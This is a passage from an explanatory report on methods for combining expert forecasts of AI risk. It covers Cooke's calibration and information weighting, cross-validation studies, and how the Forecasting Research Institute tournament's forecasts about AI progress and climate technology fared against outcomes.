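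Calibration alone would reward people for giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. The analyst chooses a background range that covers everyone's answers and calculates the share *r* of that range in each of the expert's bins. The information score is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, averaged over the questions. If the background range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 scores 0.56, and one who answers 38, 40 and 42 scores 2.58.

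An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. Any expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero. In this invented example, the cut-off is 0.05 and, for simplicity, each expert's ranges take the same form on all 20 questions.

| | Typical answer | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
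|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 20, 40, 60 | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Expert B | 34, 40, 46 | 2, 7, 9, 2 | 0.57 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| Expert C | 38, 40, 42 | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 | 2.58 | 0 |

Expert C's ranges missed the truth on nine of 20 questions, when they should have missed it on about two. Expert B was slightly overconfident but gave much narrower ranges than A, so B gets the most weight.

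Suppose the three experts give the attack on the power grid chances of 5, 2 and 40 percent. Equal weights produce an average of 15.7 percent. Performance weights produce 3.1 percent, about a fifth of that, because they give C no weight. If the seed questions were about last year's ransomware payments, C's poor ranges show that C is overconfident about those payments, but they don't show whether C is also wrong about the grid.

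Weights look good on the questions used to compute them, so a fair test has to use other questions. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke computed weights from about 80 percent of the seed questions in each of 33 studies and tested the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies calibration by information. An earlier test on 14 studies, in Clemen's *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), found no significant advantage for performance weights.

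In the later result, performance weighting won because it made the combined ranges about twice as informative, but their calibration was worse than with equal weights. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model may care most about avoiding false certainty, and could reasonably choose equal weights despite performance weighting's 26 wins. Rowe and Wright also recommend equal weights for Delphi panels.

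A second objection is that twenty seed questions, though enough to expose an expert whose 90 percent ranges keep missing, are too few to test estimates of rare events. If an expert gives each event a 1 in 1,000 chance, 20 questions can't show whether the true chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, because probably none of the events would happen in either case. In AI risk, the classical model is therefore best used for the measurable parts of a risk model, such as the number of attacks, where last year's figures can serve as seeds.

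AHP's priority weights can't be tested the way Cooke's weights can. An analyst can check Cooke's weights, which apply to experts, against facts the experts didn't know. AHP's priority weights apply to the risks or criteria themselves, and no later event can show that lives should have counted for 0.75 and reversibility for 0.25. An organiser could have experts use AHP to compare how common several kinds of AI incident were last year and then check the weights against the records, but accurate comparisons would not validate the experts' views on what matters most.

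### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy. Four were about AI performance: scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability, in percent, that each group gave to what happened.

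| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU | 7.2 | 25 |
| QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows favours the experts by a factor of about 65, but this assumes that the four results are independent. They are not, because all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022. If the four results reflect a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

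The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. It is therefore hard to credit them with better judgment in general.

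Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse. A typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions were easy to forecast with these rules because they were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

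That large gain from the median is the most useful result for a Delphi organiser. Combining answers helped much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters would have. Weighting answers by group would have helped little, because the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### What short-run errors imply about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated AI risk. The correlations are weak evidence of no relationship, since 38 mixed questions measure forecasting skill only roughly, but they give neither participants with high risk estimates nor those with low ones grounds to claim the better record.

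A catastrophe estimate depends on more than a capability forecast. For someone who holds the median views of LEAP's experts, certainty about rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 only from 2 to 5 percent. When both groups in the tournament's follow-up assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median probability of human extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. Surprising benchmark scores can close the part of the gap between the groups that comes from timelines, but they provide little evidence about whether capable systems will be hard to control or whether governments will react in time.

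Fast progress can even lower an estimate of AI risk. Suppose somebody in 2022 gave equal odds to two theories. On the first, AI able to win an Olympiad gold would have had a 20 percent chance of causing a mass-casualty disaster by now, and on the second the chance was 0.1 percent. If no such disaster has happened, she should now give the first theory about 44 percent. AI advanced faster than she expected, but she should still worry slightly less about systems at that level, though not necessarily about more capable ones.

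Waiting for the tournament's catastrophe questions to resolve won't help much either. Both groups' median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2030 were well below 1 percent. If none happens, a neutral observer who began by giving each group a 50 percent chance of being right should move to 50.1 percent for the superforecasters. The other 2030 questions are more useful. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9 percent.

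Questions about smaller harms come closer to testing views about risk, because they measure damage and not just ability. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. A simple rule that continues the growth since 2022, about 27 percent a year, gives roughly $27 billion. The FBI's figure for 2026 will show which forecast was closest, but nobody will know which of the experts' two scenarios came true until the end of 2030.
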